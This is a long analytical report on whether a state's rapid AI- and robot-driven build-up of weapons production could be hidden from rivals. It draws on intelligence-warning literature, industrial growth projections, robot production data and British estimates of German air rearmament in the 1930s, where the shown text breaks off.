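# Could a rapid AI-enabled build-up of robot and weapons production be hidden?

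## What an observer has to detect, and the two ways to be wrong

Industrial mobilization means shifting or expanding a country's factories, labour and materials to make weapons or other strategic goods in quantity. Governments have long watched their rivals for signs of it, since a country that plans or fears a large war usually needs more weapons than it has. Artificial intelligence (AI) could change the pace of mobilization. Suppose a state starts building robot plants and drone lines at several times its usual rate, with AI systems running the plants and robots doing much of the work. Would a rival find out, and how soon? Could it tell how many drones were coming, and what the state wanted them for?

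Here, the builder is the state that expands production, and the observer is the rival trying to see and measure that expansion. A surge is a rapid rise in production capacity or output. The detection lag is the time between the start of a build-up and the observer recognising it. A given lag matters more the faster the builder expands. A one-year lag matters little if output doubles every ten years, but if output doubles every six months, it will have quadrupled by the time the observer recognises the build-up.

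Soldiers use "mobilization" more broadly. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Mobilization Planning* (2010), the US manual on the subject, defines it to include calling up reservists as well as "surging and mobilizing the industrial base". The two often go together, but an industrial surge run by robots might not need a call-up.

### Capacity, output and stock

Capacity is what factories could make in a year, output is what they do make, and stock is what has piled up. Suppose a builder opens the year able to make 100,000 drones annually, works its plants at half that rate, and holds 150,000 drones. It quadruples its factory space during the year and raises production steadily to match, then fills the new lines during the year after. If it loses no drones along the way, the figures run like this:

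| | Start of year 1 | End of year 1 | End of year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity (drones per year) | 100,000 | 400,000 | 400,000 |
| Output (annual rate) | 50,000 | 200,000 | 400,000 |
| Stock (drones) | 150,000 | 275,000 | 575,000 |

At the end of year 1, someone counting drones in depots finds a rise of 83 per cent, while someone measuring factory floors finds a fourfold rise. Both are right, but using one number in place of another leads to errors. An observer who reads capacity as stock concludes that the builder has 400,000 drones when it has 275,000. An observer who assumes that year 2 will add the same 125,000 drones as year 1 misses more than half of the 300,000 added that year.

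### Existence, identity, quantity, purpose

Detection can also be partial. Ikani (2025) argues in *Beyond the Binary* that warning lies on a spectrum from full success to complete failure. For weapons production, it helps to split detection into four levels. The observer may learn that the builder is making something (existence), what it is (identity), how much of it there is (quantity), and what it is for (purpose).

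In an invented example, a hall of 60,000 square metres with its own electrical substation goes up outside an inland city, and a commercial satellite photographs it. The photograph establishes that the factory exists, but it is harder to establish what the factory makes. The owner has registered it as a maker of warehouse robots, but the motors, batteries and cameras arriving by truck would suit an attack drone about equally well. Plants and goods that can serve both civilian and military ends are called dual-use. Suppose an engineer who has left the firm tells the observer that the factory makes drones, and that each of its 40 work cells finishes two an hour. The factory would make 160,000 drones a year on one eight-hour shift, 250 days a year, or 672,000 running day and night for 350 days. The roof would look the same in either case, and the staff car park, which might reveal a night shift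 elsewhere, is not much help in a plant full of robots.

Even with an exact count, the observer might still not know what the production was for. *A Watchman for All Seasons*, Davis's article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, lists several motives that could lie behind the same military activity: preparing an attack, guarding against an imagined one, or bluffing in support of a political move. The invented plant could also be making drones for export. Russia's troop build-up around Ukraine in 2021–22 raised the same problem, though with soldiers rather than factories. Journalists and the public followed it on satellite images, as an article in War on the Rocks notes, but Ukrainian officials still struggled to judge what it meant.

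The purpose of a build-up is sometimes easier to detect than its size, so the four levels have no fixed order of difficulty. Cynthia Grabo, who worked on strategic warning for the US government for three decades, described such cases in *Anticipating Surprise* (2002), which she wrote in the early 1970s as a classified textbook. During the Vietnam War, she recalled, nobody doubted that North Vietnam meant to push enough supplies through Laos to sustain its units in the south, but analysts found it very hard to tell how much was getting through. Something similar could happen with a hostile state whose aims are plain but whose factories are closed to outsiders.

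Observers have five main ways to detect a build-up. Satellites and aircraft provide images of construction, storage yards and traffic. Signals interception captures what managers, officials and machines transmit. Human sources, from recruited spies to indiscreet engineers, can describe what happens inside the factories. Public records, such as trade statistics, company filings and job advertisements, show some of what a builder buys and whom it hires. Inspectors can count what is on site if an agreement lets them in.

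### Overestimates, underestimates and false alarms

An observer can overestimate or underestimate what a rival has, as judged later from the rival's own records. The harm from an underestimate is more obvious. Grabo judged that Chinese deployments to Manchuria in the autumn of 1950 were probably at least double most American estimates. The offensive that followed nearly brought disaster on the US and allied forces in Korea. The estimates were low partly because the specialists who kept the official list of Chinese units would not move a unit on their maps until they could identify it. Grabo reckoned that this rule delayed warning of the build-up by at least six weeks. Demanding proof prevents some false alarms but lengthens the detection lag.

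Overestimates do their damage more slowly. Grabo remarked that the inflated American estimates of Soviet missiles in the late 1950s had done the United States no real harm, and that some people might even call their effect on budgets beneficial. This seems too relaxed, because money spent countering missiles that don't exist is wasted, and the rival may build more in response. In *Warning Intelligence* (1987), Grabo worried more about over-reaction in a crisis, when a large mobilization against an uncertain threat could provoke a pre-emptive strike or set off a series of responses that leads to a war neither side wanted.

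These errors have no simple correction, because some are overestimates and others are underestimates. Grabo noted that in the 1950s US intelligence greatly overestimated Soviet missile forces while underestimating Soviet ground forces, quite likely by a third or more.

The rarer weapons plants are, the larger the share of alarms that are false. Suppose an observer screens 1,000 large new plants abroad, 10 of which belong to a hidden build-up of weapons production. The screening catches 90 per cent of the weapons plants and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the civilian ones. It flags 9 weapons plants and about 50 civilian plants, so roughly 85 per cent of the alarms are false, even though the screening classifies about 95 per cent of all plants correctly.

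The same calculation in odds shows how much a second sign would help. Before screening, the odds that a given plant belongs to the surge are 1 to 99. A flag is 18 times as likely for a weapons plant as for a civilian one (90 per cent against 5), so it raises the odds to 18 to 99, or a probability of about 15 per cent. A second sign of equal quality multiplies the odds by 18 again, which raises the probability to 77 per cent. But an observer who insists on both signs misses 19 per cent of the weapons plants instead of 10. The second sign must also be independent of the first, which another photograph of the same roof is not. Analysts in live crises constantly run into what Grabo called false confirmation, in which the same information arrives by apparently separate routes.

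The chance that a flag is right depends on the base rate, which is the share of new plants that are part of a surge. If that share were 10 per cent, a single flag would be right two times in three. But there is no series of past AI-enabled surges from which to calculate it. When an event seems unique, people tend to think it probable if they can easily imagine a story leading to it and dismiss it if they can't, according to *Biases in Estimating Probabilities*, a chapter in Richards Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*. This is a poor substitute for a frequency and could make an estimate too high or too low.

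An alarm that is probably false can still be worth acting on. If missing a real surge does 20 times as much harm as responding to a false one, a response is worthwhile whenever the probability of a real surge exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5 per cent. The single flag, at 15 per cent, is well above that threshold. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* cites a rough calculation that mass surveillance for terrorist plots could produce tens of millions of false alarms for each real threat, but it also observes that fire alarms are well worth having even though most are false. Grabo's example was Pearl Harbor, where commanders would probably have dispersed the fleet if Japan had been judged in early December 1941 to have even a 10 per cent chance of attacking.

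Dispersing a fleet costs much less than matching a rival's factories, though. A sensible observer would therefore have several thresholds for acting, from a low one for ordering more satellite passes to a much higher one for mobilizing its own industry. Waiting for better evidence is also risky, because if the rival builds quickly, the observer could run out of time to respond while the evidence is still improving. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* models the analyst's choice between raising the alarm now and waiting to learn more, and takes into account the time that a response needs.

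Always assuming the worst doesn't work either, because people stop listening. Davis recalled that analysts warned repeatedly about North Korea in the year before its attack of June 1950, and each time the activity north of the border turned out to be preparation for manoeuvres. He also noted that warning analysts look for departures from a norm, which gradually shifts as unusual activity becomes routine. If every industrial country is building robot plants, one more will not stand out.

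### Why mobilization counts as a sign of war

Since about 1948, US intelligence agencies have kept lists of "indicators", steps that a rival would have to take, or might take, before starting a war. Grabo wrote that one of these steps, the declaration of general mobilization, was historically often the decisive sign that war was close or unavoidable.

Her argument rests partly on visibility, since outsiders can at least hope to observe some of what large preparations involve, but mostly on cost. A government can threaten, or put troops on alert, at little expense. Her examples of costlier steps are calling up half a million reservists and running a crash programme to produce combat aircraft or landing craft, both of which place a substantial burden on the economy. Leaders rarely do such things for show, because "There are cheaper ways to bluff". She therefore concludes that an extraordinary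 build-up is often the best single indication of intent.

Grabo conceded that a costly build-up may be defensive. The United States and the Soviet Union armed against each other for four decades without fighting directly. Her rule is more persuasive when a build-up is sudden, disruptive and larger than defence requires, and even then it gives only a probability.

Weapons production fits the scheme awkwardly. In *How We Would Know When China Is Preparing to Invade Taiwan*, John Culver (2022), a former CIA analyst, argued that preparations for such a war would give reliable indications. One of them, the Taipei Times (2022) reported, is that output of key munitions would have to rise at least a year before an invasion. Yet Grabo noted that compilers of indicator lists had already dropped some very slow preparations, because a programme to build many submarines, say, reveals little about a war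 at some unknown later date. Weapons production is therefore useful as evidence mostly when it is a crash programme. If AI shortened factory-building from years to months, more industrial preparation would fall within the period that warning analysts watch.

It might also remove some of the signs they watch for. Grabo judged that a state could hardly hide a full mobilization, but that a closed society could more easily hide a partial one, and that US intelligence was often more likely to notice the movement of a single submarine than the call-up of half a million men. Strain on civilian life frequently revealed such efforts, as when the army took trucks from farms, or fuel and meat ran short. Robots need no food, and a plant that needs few workers takes few from elsewhere, although it still needs electricity, metals and chips. *State of War, State of Mind* argues more broadly that mobilization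 in this century will centre on dual-use technology and look different from the industrial mobilization of the last century, and that intelligence services are badly placed to detect it.

Waiting for certainty does not solve the problem. In *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, Copple (2024) uses Pearl Harbor and the 1973 Yom Kippur War to argue that plans that depend on an unmistakable signal can end in disaster.

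### Why past estimates are worth studying

Judgments about national security are hard to score because important events are rare, officials seldom state how sure they are, and the judgments that matter most tend to be classified (Friedman 2025, *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*). Estimates of a rival's arms production are a partial exception. They often contain numbers, and in several cases historians have since gained access to both the estimates and the rival's own production records, so they can calculate the error. Grabo recommended the declassified records of the Second World War to students of warning intelligence for similar reasons, and thought that the problems of analysis had hardly changed since.

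The comparison can mislead. An estimate that was wrong may still have been reasonable given the evidence at the time, and a historian with the full files has more information than an analyst had during a crisis. The sample is also skewed. Germany's files became available because Germany lost the war, and many Soviet files became available because the Soviet Union collapsed. The record also omits any build-up that nobody ever discovered.

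## How large and how fast an AI-enabled surge could be

No state has yet attempted an AI-enabled surge, so estimates of its size and speed are projections. Some researchers estimate how fast industry could grow once AI and robots do all the labour, while others estimate how quickly ordinary managers and workers could raise robot production if demand suddenly soared. Their estimates are fairly close for the first few years but diverge widely after that. Most are given as a doubling time, the time it takes for output or the number of robots to double.

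### More output from the workers a state already has

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, starts with AI directing human workers. An AI system could watch each worker through a phone's camera and microphone, give advice on the spot, and replan the whole factory from what it learned. Davidson and Hadshar multiply three rough gains: workers become about twice as productive, firms run about three times better, and about twice as many people do manual work because AI has taken over office jobs. The product is 12, which they round down to 10, and they think this tenfold rise could come within a few years.

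The evidence for these factors is thin. Studies of mostly manual jobs find that the very best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times the average, and top firms about three times the average. The calculation assumes that AI could bring nearly everyone up to that level. It also assumes that the extra workers would have enough machines and materials, since a drone workshop that is short of motors can't raise its output with faster workers.

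An observer measuring factory floor space would miss even a threefold gain in output, because it would happen inside existing buildings. The visible signs would be more deliveries, more finished goods leaving, and probably more electricity use.

### Robots that build robots

In the next stage, robots replace the workers and make more robots. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the doubling time in two ways, assuming today's physical technology and unlimited cheap AI to run it.

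Davidson and Hadshar estimate how long US factories would take to duplicate their physical capital. In 2022, US manufacturers used $5.4 trillion of physical capital to produce $2.6 trillion of value (the note misprints both figures as billions). If all of that value took the form of new factories and machines, duplicating the original capital would take 5.4 ÷ 2.6, or about two years. This rough estimate assumes the new machines sit idle until the doubling is complete. If each one went to work at once, the same figures would give about 17 months. The estimate also ignores wear, which would lengthen the doubling time. Davidson and Hadshar add that complex factories often take more than a year to build and that the calculation leaves out labour costs, but that automated plants could run day and night. They think superhuman management might then shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to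 four, and settle on about a year or less.

The other calculation estimates how soon a humanoid robot would earn back its price. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times the hours, at twice the average worker's pace, would do $240,000 worth of work a year. At a price of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

A doubling time of five months is too fast, as Davidson and Hadshar point out. The $100,000 includes only a small charge for the factory, because the maker spreads that cost over perhaps ten years. If the robot population doubles every year, new factories have to pay for themselves within a year, which multiplies that part of the cost by ten. A five-month doubling would also require building factories in weeks, and they now take one to two years. These corrections raise the estimate to between one and two years, and savings on human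 engineers and managers bring it back to about one. Davidson and Hadshar give this method less weight than the first. Their main text gives an initial doubling time of about a year, but their appendix ends with "a few years".

Doubling times would then shorten as robots became cheaper to make. Based on how costs have fallen in other industries, Davidson and Hadshar expect the robot population to double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings. The population then grows 8-fold in three years, 64-fold in four and a half, and 512-fold in five and a quarter. If this pattern continued, the population would become infinite at six years, so something must slow its growth before then. Davidson and Hadshar base their upper limit on growth speed on biology, where rat populations can double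 in about six weeks and fruit flies in days. This shows at most that such speeds are physically possible. The one-year doubling time is much more useful to a rival planning for the next decade.

### What 402 industries need from one another

A single ratio for all of manufacturing hides the fact that factories depend on mines, power stations and each other. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, includes these links by using input-output analysis. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do the work humans can do, at a competitive cost.)

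An input-output table lists what each industry buys from every other industry to make a dollar's worth of its product. For example, aluminium producers buy ore, electricity and machining, and aircraft makers buy aluminium. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment that each industry owns. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and his 1945 projection of US steel needs for 1950 was accurate to within a couple of percentage points. American military planners then used the method to study how fast industry could remobilize for a war with the Soviet Union.

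A toy economy shows how production recipes determine a growth rate. Suppose one machine can build one new machine a year, and each new machine needs ten tonnes of steel, which takes another machine half a year to make. Each new machine then requires one and a half machine-years of work, so 150 machines can add 100 a year. If the new machines go straight to work and nothing wears out, the stock doubles in a little over a year. If making the steel took more machine time, growth would be slower, even if building each machine took no longer.

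For a whole economy the condition is

$$x = Ax + Dx + gKx$$

where $x$ lists the output of every industry, $Ax$ is what the industries use up as ingredients, $Dx$ replaces worn-out equipment, and $gKx$ is the new equipment needed to grow at rate $g$. The $g$ that balances the equation with positive output in every industry is the fastest steady growth possible when nothing goes to consumers. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find it.

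Binder models an economy using the 2017 US input-output tables, which list what each of 402 industries needs for production, but replaces the workers with robots and computer chips. The resulting economy doubles in about a year, or in well under two years once construction delays are included. If half of its output goes to consumers, it doubles every 20 months. Today's economy takes decades to double, mainly because people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, since building more factories is of little use without workers to staff them.

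The result holds under quite large changes in the assumptions. In the more technical *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (2026), Binder assumes robots and computing are ten times as expensive, and the doubling time rises to just over two years. Tables for other rich countries give similar growth rates. Binder found no reliable data for China, but expects its growth rate to be somewhat higher because its industry uses more labour and less machinery. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* removes offices and other things that only human workers need, and allows cheaper, shorter-lived equipment and some older production methods that used fewer machines. The doubling time then falls to between four and eight months, although Binder says several of these adjustments are uncertain.

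### The slow first years

These rates apply to an economy that already consists mostly of machinery, metals and construction. Today's economy makes a lot of consumer goods and few machine tools. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* models the transition. It holds consumption at its present level and uses electricity output as the best single measure of the economy's size. If plants run at today's hours, the first doubling of electricity output takes 4.3 years, the second 1.9 and the third 1.5. Running all equipment around the clock shortens the first doubling to 2.4 years, but realistic construction delays lengthen it again to about four.

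Other parts of the economy grow much sooner. Output of machinery and basic metals doubles within months, because the economy makes so little of them today compared with what rapid growth needs. The number of robots rises from almost none to tens of millions within a few years. An observer who tracked only national electricity output could miss most of this growth at first, even though orders for machine tools were already rising sharply.

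A military race would push states to invest more of their output, as Binder notes. But investing more than about 70 per cent brings almost no further gain, because the limit is then how fast the industries that make machines can expand.

Weapons production could surge before the whole economy doubles, though. Arms production is usually a small part of a large industrial economy, so a government can divert machines, metal and power to it from other industries. Weapons output could then multiply several times while national output barely changed. For the early years, how fast particular industries have expanded in the past may be a better guide than the economy's doubling time.

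### Scaling up with human managers and workers

Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, take this approach. Denain works at Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, and Rivière is a professional forecaster. They assume that human engineers, managers and factory workers run the expansion. Their starting point is production in 2025:

| Type of robot | Output in 2025 | Recent doubling time |
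|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots (mostly vacuum cleaners) | 33 million | 3.5 years |

The rapid growth in humanoid robots may not last, since it starts from a tiny base and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. The trend has held up so far. If the half-yearly number keeps doubling every six months, a total of 16,000 in 2025 implies about 21,000 in the first half of 2026, and most published counts are near or above that.

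Counts of humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026 vary widely. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports worldwide totals of 19,100 from the research firm Smart Analytics Global and more than 22,000 from Counterpoint Research, while a Chinese industry alliance claimed over 30,000 from Chinese makers alone. Gasgoo's *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (2026) reports a count of nearly 25,000 from the market researcher IDC. Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) cites another Chinese industry body, which put China's shipments above 40,000. The highest figure is more than twice the lowest, even though companies sell these robots openly and are eager to publicise them. Differences in what counts as a humanoid may explain part of the gap. A rival trying to count robots from a closed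 military plant would have much less information.

To see how a sudden rise in demand might change these trends, Denain and Rivière looked at earlier cases. The table shows the factor by which annual production grew each year, before and after the shock:

| Case | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| US fighter aircraft, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 |
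| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 |
| First-person-view drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 |
| US and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 |

One estimate, based on the cases judged most comparable, is that a shock multiplies the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. Drones, wheeled robots and robotic arms would then double every 10 to 16 months, and four-legged robots every 5 to 8. Rubber and drones fall outside the range, on opposite sides. The drone figure also looks low for a product whose makers went from small workshops to producing more than two million a year.

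If the shock came at the end of 2027, they think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. For drones, 100 to 200 million a year looks achievable. Commercial forecasts, which assume no such shock, are lower. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts shipments of just over 510,000 humanoids in 2030. In Binder's model, where robots do the work, the total number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year. Binder calls the two paths broadly comparable until the wider economy starts to expand.

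### How long a factory takes

Most robots are made in factories, so output can't rise far above its existing trend until new factories open. Denain and Rivière estimate that a robot factory in China usually takes 10 to 12 months to build, or 6 to 9 with unlimited money. In most Western countries it takes two years or more. Their main example of a fast build is Tesla's car plant in Shanghai, which went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Converting an existing car plant takes 6 to 10 months in the United States, so a Western builder would save a lot of time by reusing old plants.

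Tesla is now trying both methods with its humanoid robot, Optimus. It stopped making two car models at its Fremont plant in California in early May 2026 and converted their line to robots. *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) summarises a report in The Information that Tesla was making several hundred robots a week by August. Tesla's managers want more than 1,000 a week by the end of the year and about 20,000 eventually. Most of the robots so far have been used for testing and data collection, and those at work in Tesla's plants do specific tasks in supervised areas.

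Tesla is also building a robot factory in Texas. *Tesla's Optimus Ramps Up* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the site was bare ground at the end of March and that by September aerial video showed most of the main steel structure in place. The construction could be followed without spying, but there is less public information about output. Tesla's October update gave no production target, according to *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target* (EconoTimes, 2026).

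### The parts that would run out

A finished factory still needs parts. Denain and Rivière divided the world's output of each component by the number a robot needs. Cameras, bearings, batteries and wiring are plentiful enough for a tenfold or even hundredfold rise in robot production. The tightest limit is the supply of precision reducers, the gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint.

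The reference design for a humanoid uses six planetary reducers, which carry heavy loads in joints such as the thighs, and four cycloidal reducers, which are common in elbows. The world makes about three million planetary and two million cycloidal reducers a year. Either supply would limit production to 500,000 humanoids a year, about 30 times the 2025 output, even if humanoid makers got every reducer. More dexterous hands would lower that limit. The current Optimus has roughly 50 actuators in each hand and could need three or more times as many reducers as the reference design.

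The ceiling on output can rise because reducers need tolerances of micrometres rather than nanometres and can be made without clean rooms. Denain and Rivière expect output to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 on present plans, and think a demand shock could raise it 10- to 30-fold.

The quality of parts may limit production as much as their quantity. Lambert reported that the Optimus had fragile hands and that some suppliers could not maintain quality at volume. Figure, an American robot maker that has demonstrated a pace of one humanoid an hour, said its largest challenge was yield and production speed. It had to vet hundreds of suppliers to improve them.

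### Floor space and staff

Denain and Rivière estimate how big the plants would be from RoboFab, a 70,000-square-foot factory where the robot maker Agility aims to build 10,000 humanoids a year. They assume that 60 per cent of that target is realistic, which gives about 0.09 robots per square foot per year. Car plants produce about 0.1 vehicles per square foot per year.

At that density, a million humanoids a year would need about 11 million square feet, or one square kilometre. Ten million a year would need 110 million square feet, which they equate to 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. For comparison, Elon Musk's companies plan a chip factory of 100 million square feet, five times the size of the world's largest existing building, according to *Everything's bigger in Texas* (Hong, 2026).

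The number of robots a factory can make per square foot is very uncertain, because nobody yet runs a humanoid plant at full volume. RoboFab now makes only 150 to 500 robots a year. Tesla hopes eventually to make 10 million a year at a Texas factory that is part of an expansion of just over 5.2 million square feet, according to Construction Owners' *Tesla Accelerates Giga Texas Expansion With Dedicated Optimus Robot Factory* (2026). Even if the robot factory filled the whole expansion, its planned output per square foot would be more than 20 times what Denain and Rivière assume.

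| Basis for the density | Robots per square foot per year | Floor space for one million a year |
|---|---|---|
| RoboFab today, at 500 a year | 0.007 | 140 million sq ft (13 km²) |
| 60 per cent of RoboFab's target | 0.09 | 11 million sq ft (1 km²) |
| Tesla's long-term plan for Texas | 1.9 | 0.5 million sq ft (0.05 km²) |

The top row describes a plant that is barely in use, and the bottom row describes a target. The middle figure is the most believable, mainly because it is close to the figure for car plants, and carmakers have had a century of practice. Still, an observer who used it to estimate robot output from floor space could easily be wrong by a factor of several. Satellite images show only roof area, which for a three-storey plant is about a third of the floor space. The figure also leaves out the separate factories that make motors, reducers and batteries.

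People would be easier to notice than floor space. Denain and Rivière estimate, based on battery and car plants, that factories making ten million humanoids a year would take about 40,000 workers to build and 40,000 to 120,000 to run. Dividing by ten gives about 4,000 builders and 4,000 to 12,000 operators for one million a year. RoboFab plans 500 staff for its 70,000 square feet. If larger factories needed as many workers per square foot, making ten million a year would take nearly 800,000 people.

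None of this arithmetic applies to small drones. Ukraine's producers increased output in workshops before they had purpose-built factories, so Denain and Rivière expect drone production to respond to a demand shock faster than humanoid production. Propellers and possibly chips are the parts most likely to run short, and propellers are much easier to mass-produce than reducers. A builder that wanted weapons quickly and secretly would have good reason to choose small drones over humanoid robots.

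### Objections to explosive growth

Most economists expect AI to add a few percentage points to growth at best. Binder replies that they usually assume AI will never do most human work, and cites a Nobel laureate who estimated that AI would add about 1 per cent to US output over a decade, in effect by assuming it would stay at its 2023 level. If AI can replace human labour throughout industry, that estimate is of little use. But Binder's own figures depend just as heavily on the assumption of full automation.

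The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* disputes models in which more researchers, human or artificial, produce more ideas and so ever faster growth. It accepts that AI will speed up technological progress, but predicts an effect on growth orders of magnitude smaller than those models do. This objection matters less for Binder's calculation, which assumes no new ideas, only the copying of existing machines.

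Another objection is that some tasks will be hard to automate and will hold back the rest. Binder answers that if humans still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could take it on, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short again. Binder also thinks slow adoption would delay the growth by a few years but not prevent it. Such a delay would still matter in an arms race, because a rival might notice the build-up in that time.

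Parts supply is harder to dismiss as a constraint. In the discussion below *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, one reader argued that advanced chips could be the main bottleneck, because money may not be enough to expand such a complex industry quickly. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital required, but conceded that the tables, which record purchases in dollars, could hide a bottleneck inside a broader industry. For example, they could show a healthy machinery sector while a shortage of one small component, the precision reducer, holds up robot production.

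Readers also asked who would buy all this output. In a weapons surge, the state would be the buyer, and an arms race puts no obvious limit on its demand.

80,000 Hours' *How quickly could robots scale up?* gives a more aggressive estimate. It suggests that converted car factories could bring production to a billion robots within five years if robots become capable enough, though it allows that this could take much longer. It also guesses that help from superintelligent AI could make the expansion 2 to 10 times faster than past ones. Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) is an interview with Binder. The person who reposted it on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's work shows such growth to be possible but does very little to establish how likely it is. That seems right. For the first two or three years, factory building times and parts supply are a firmer basis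 for planning than the doubling times of a fully automated economy.

### What automation removes from view

Automation would remove most of the workers, along with their canteens, car parks and commuter traffic. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* attributes the largest savings on buildings to offices, which an automated firm doesn't need.

The robots and servers that replace the workers would be fairly inconspicuous. Binder assumes that a robot draws about 1 kilowatt and does the work of four full-time employees, and that a 12-kilowatt server can do the mental work of about 130 employees. On those figures, 30,000 robots and some 900 servers could replace the 120,000 people who might run plants for ten million humanoids a year. Together they would draw about 40 megawatts, or 2 megawatts for each of the 20 plants, and the servers could be in another province. The computing estimate is very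 loose. If the work took 100 times as much computing, the servers alone would need about 1.1 gigawatts.

The power and materials needed for production do not shrink in the same way. A tonne of steel takes the same raw materials however many hours a week the mill runs. Ten million finished robots would also draw about 10 gigawatts when all of them were working.

Buildings and machine tools are an intermediate case. Running plants day and night reduces the number needed for a given output, but a surge still needs new halls and equipment once the existing ones are at capacity. Machine tools are already in short supply, according to Binder, and the economy would have to make many more before it could make tens of millions of robots. Robot crews could speed up construction, but Binder notes that they would still have to wait for concrete to harden and furnace linings to cure.

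## How Britain and France estimated German rearmament, 1933–39

The German air force grew at least tenfold between 1934 and 1939, according to ibiblio's *The 'Dreadful Note of Preparation'*, a chapter of Denis Richards's history of the Royal Air Force (RAF). It doubled about every 18 months, roughly the pace that Binder projects for an economy run by robots. Britain and France tried to measure this growth as it happened. Aircraft are the most useful case because British officials feared bombers more than any other German weapon and constantly argued about how many Germany had.

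### What Germany hid before 1935

The Treaty of Versailles of 1919 limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned military aircraft. The Inter-Allied Military Commission of Control inspected German barracks and arms factories until early 1927, but it could inspect only what was in Germany. In December 1921 the German Defence Ministry sent envoys to Russia to discuss building aircraft and training aircrew, according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare. German firms built some aircraft abroad and passed others off as civilian or sports planes, according to the RAF Museum's *The Rise of the Luftwaffe*. By 1931 the German military was secretly running four fighter squadrons and eight light reconnaissance squadrons, according to another Weapons and Warfare article.

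The inspectors had left six years before Hitler came to power in 1933 and the large build-up began. Britain and France therefore relied on attachés, agents and newspapers, so their record in the 1930s provides little evidence about how well inspection works.

*British Estimates of German Military Strength and Intentions 1934-1939* (Purves, 1966) quotes a speech about German factories by Winston Churchill, who was then out of office and a critic of the government's defence policy. Churchill said that because the Germans had to prepare in secret, they had spread the making of nuts, bolts and small parts over many small firms, and the big plants only assembled them. He thought this also made production much faster than in Britain.

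Other secrets were harder to keep. In May 1934 a Daily Express reporter described a huge aerodrome at Celle. Woods hid it from road and rail, three hangars were finished, and workmen were building barracks. Hanover already had a civil airport a few miles away, so the reporter concluded that the new one was purely military. The Germans arrested him just after he sent the article, according to *Germany's Air Strength*, a report in Papers Past, an archive of New Zealand newspapers.

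Some German officials hardly tried to hide the build-up. In June 1933 one of them told the British air attaché in Berlin that it was useless to try to keep air rearmament secret. He later took this back, but the attaché suspected that the German government had arranged the conversation to see how Britain would react. Purves also reports that when the attaché pointed out two new express mail planes to an official's wife, she replied that she supposed they were the new single-seat fighters.

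Germany stopped pretending it had no air force in March 1935, when military aircraft flew over Berlin and the air minister, Hermann Göring, announced that the country had long had one, as Time's *GERMANY* reported. The British air attaché wrote home that he would now cause "no diplomatic embarrassment if I happen to see a war aeroplane" (quoted from the archives in Wark (1982), *British Intelligence on the German Air Force and Aircraft Industry, 1933–1939*).

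### Counting factories and counting squadrons

The Industrial Intelligence Centre, a small British office under Desmond Morton, studied the German economy. It mostly estimated capacity, counting factories, workers and materials to work out what they could produce. The Air Ministry was more interested in "first-line strength", meaning the part of Germany's aircraft stock that was ready to fight, in squadrons at operational airfields with large reserves behind them. It assumed that Germany would form these squadrons in an orderly way, training men and filling reserves as it went.

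The Air Ministry forecast German air strength by multiplying the number of squadrons by the number of aircraft in each. According to ibiblio's *Disarmament and Rearmament*, a chapter of Basil Collier's official history of British home defence, the ministry learned in 1934 of a German plan for 576 first-line aircraft by October 1935, in 48 squadrons of 12. By November it had information on a second stage, which would raise the total to 1,368 aircraft in 114 squadrons by October 1936. The ministry later cut this forecast to 1,026 because it decided that three of every 12 aircraft were really reserves, although nothing had changed in Germany.

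The Foreign Office thought these forecasts too low. Its permanent head, Robert Vansittart, had built a private network of German informants, including one in the German Air Ministry who supplied budget figures and details of construction. Anthony Eden, then a junior minister, wrote on one British Air Ministry note that he shared "the prevalent scepticism of Air Ministry estimates".

On 5 November 1934 the Centre and the Air Ministry issued a joint paper, *The German aircraft industry*, one of a series that continued through 1938. Three weeks later Stanley Baldwin, speaking for the government, told Parliament how German air strength compared with Britain's. Baldwin's comparison, as Purves reconstructs it from Air Ministry figures, went like this:

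1. Germany had between 600 and 1,000 military aircraft. Take the higher figure.
2. Allow for reserves on the British scale. That leaves about 250 aircraft in first-line units.
3. Britain had 560 first-line aircraft at home, so German strength was less than half of Britain's.

According to Collier, Germany had 565 aircraft of first-line types at the end of 1934, many without engines or other parts, and its squadrons held 146 of them. The Air Ministry's estimate of 250 was about 70 per cent too high, mainly because it started from too high a total. If the Ministry had applied the same one-in-four ratio to the true total, it would have got 141. That is close to the true figure partly by luck, since the Germans had only just begun to fill their squadrons.

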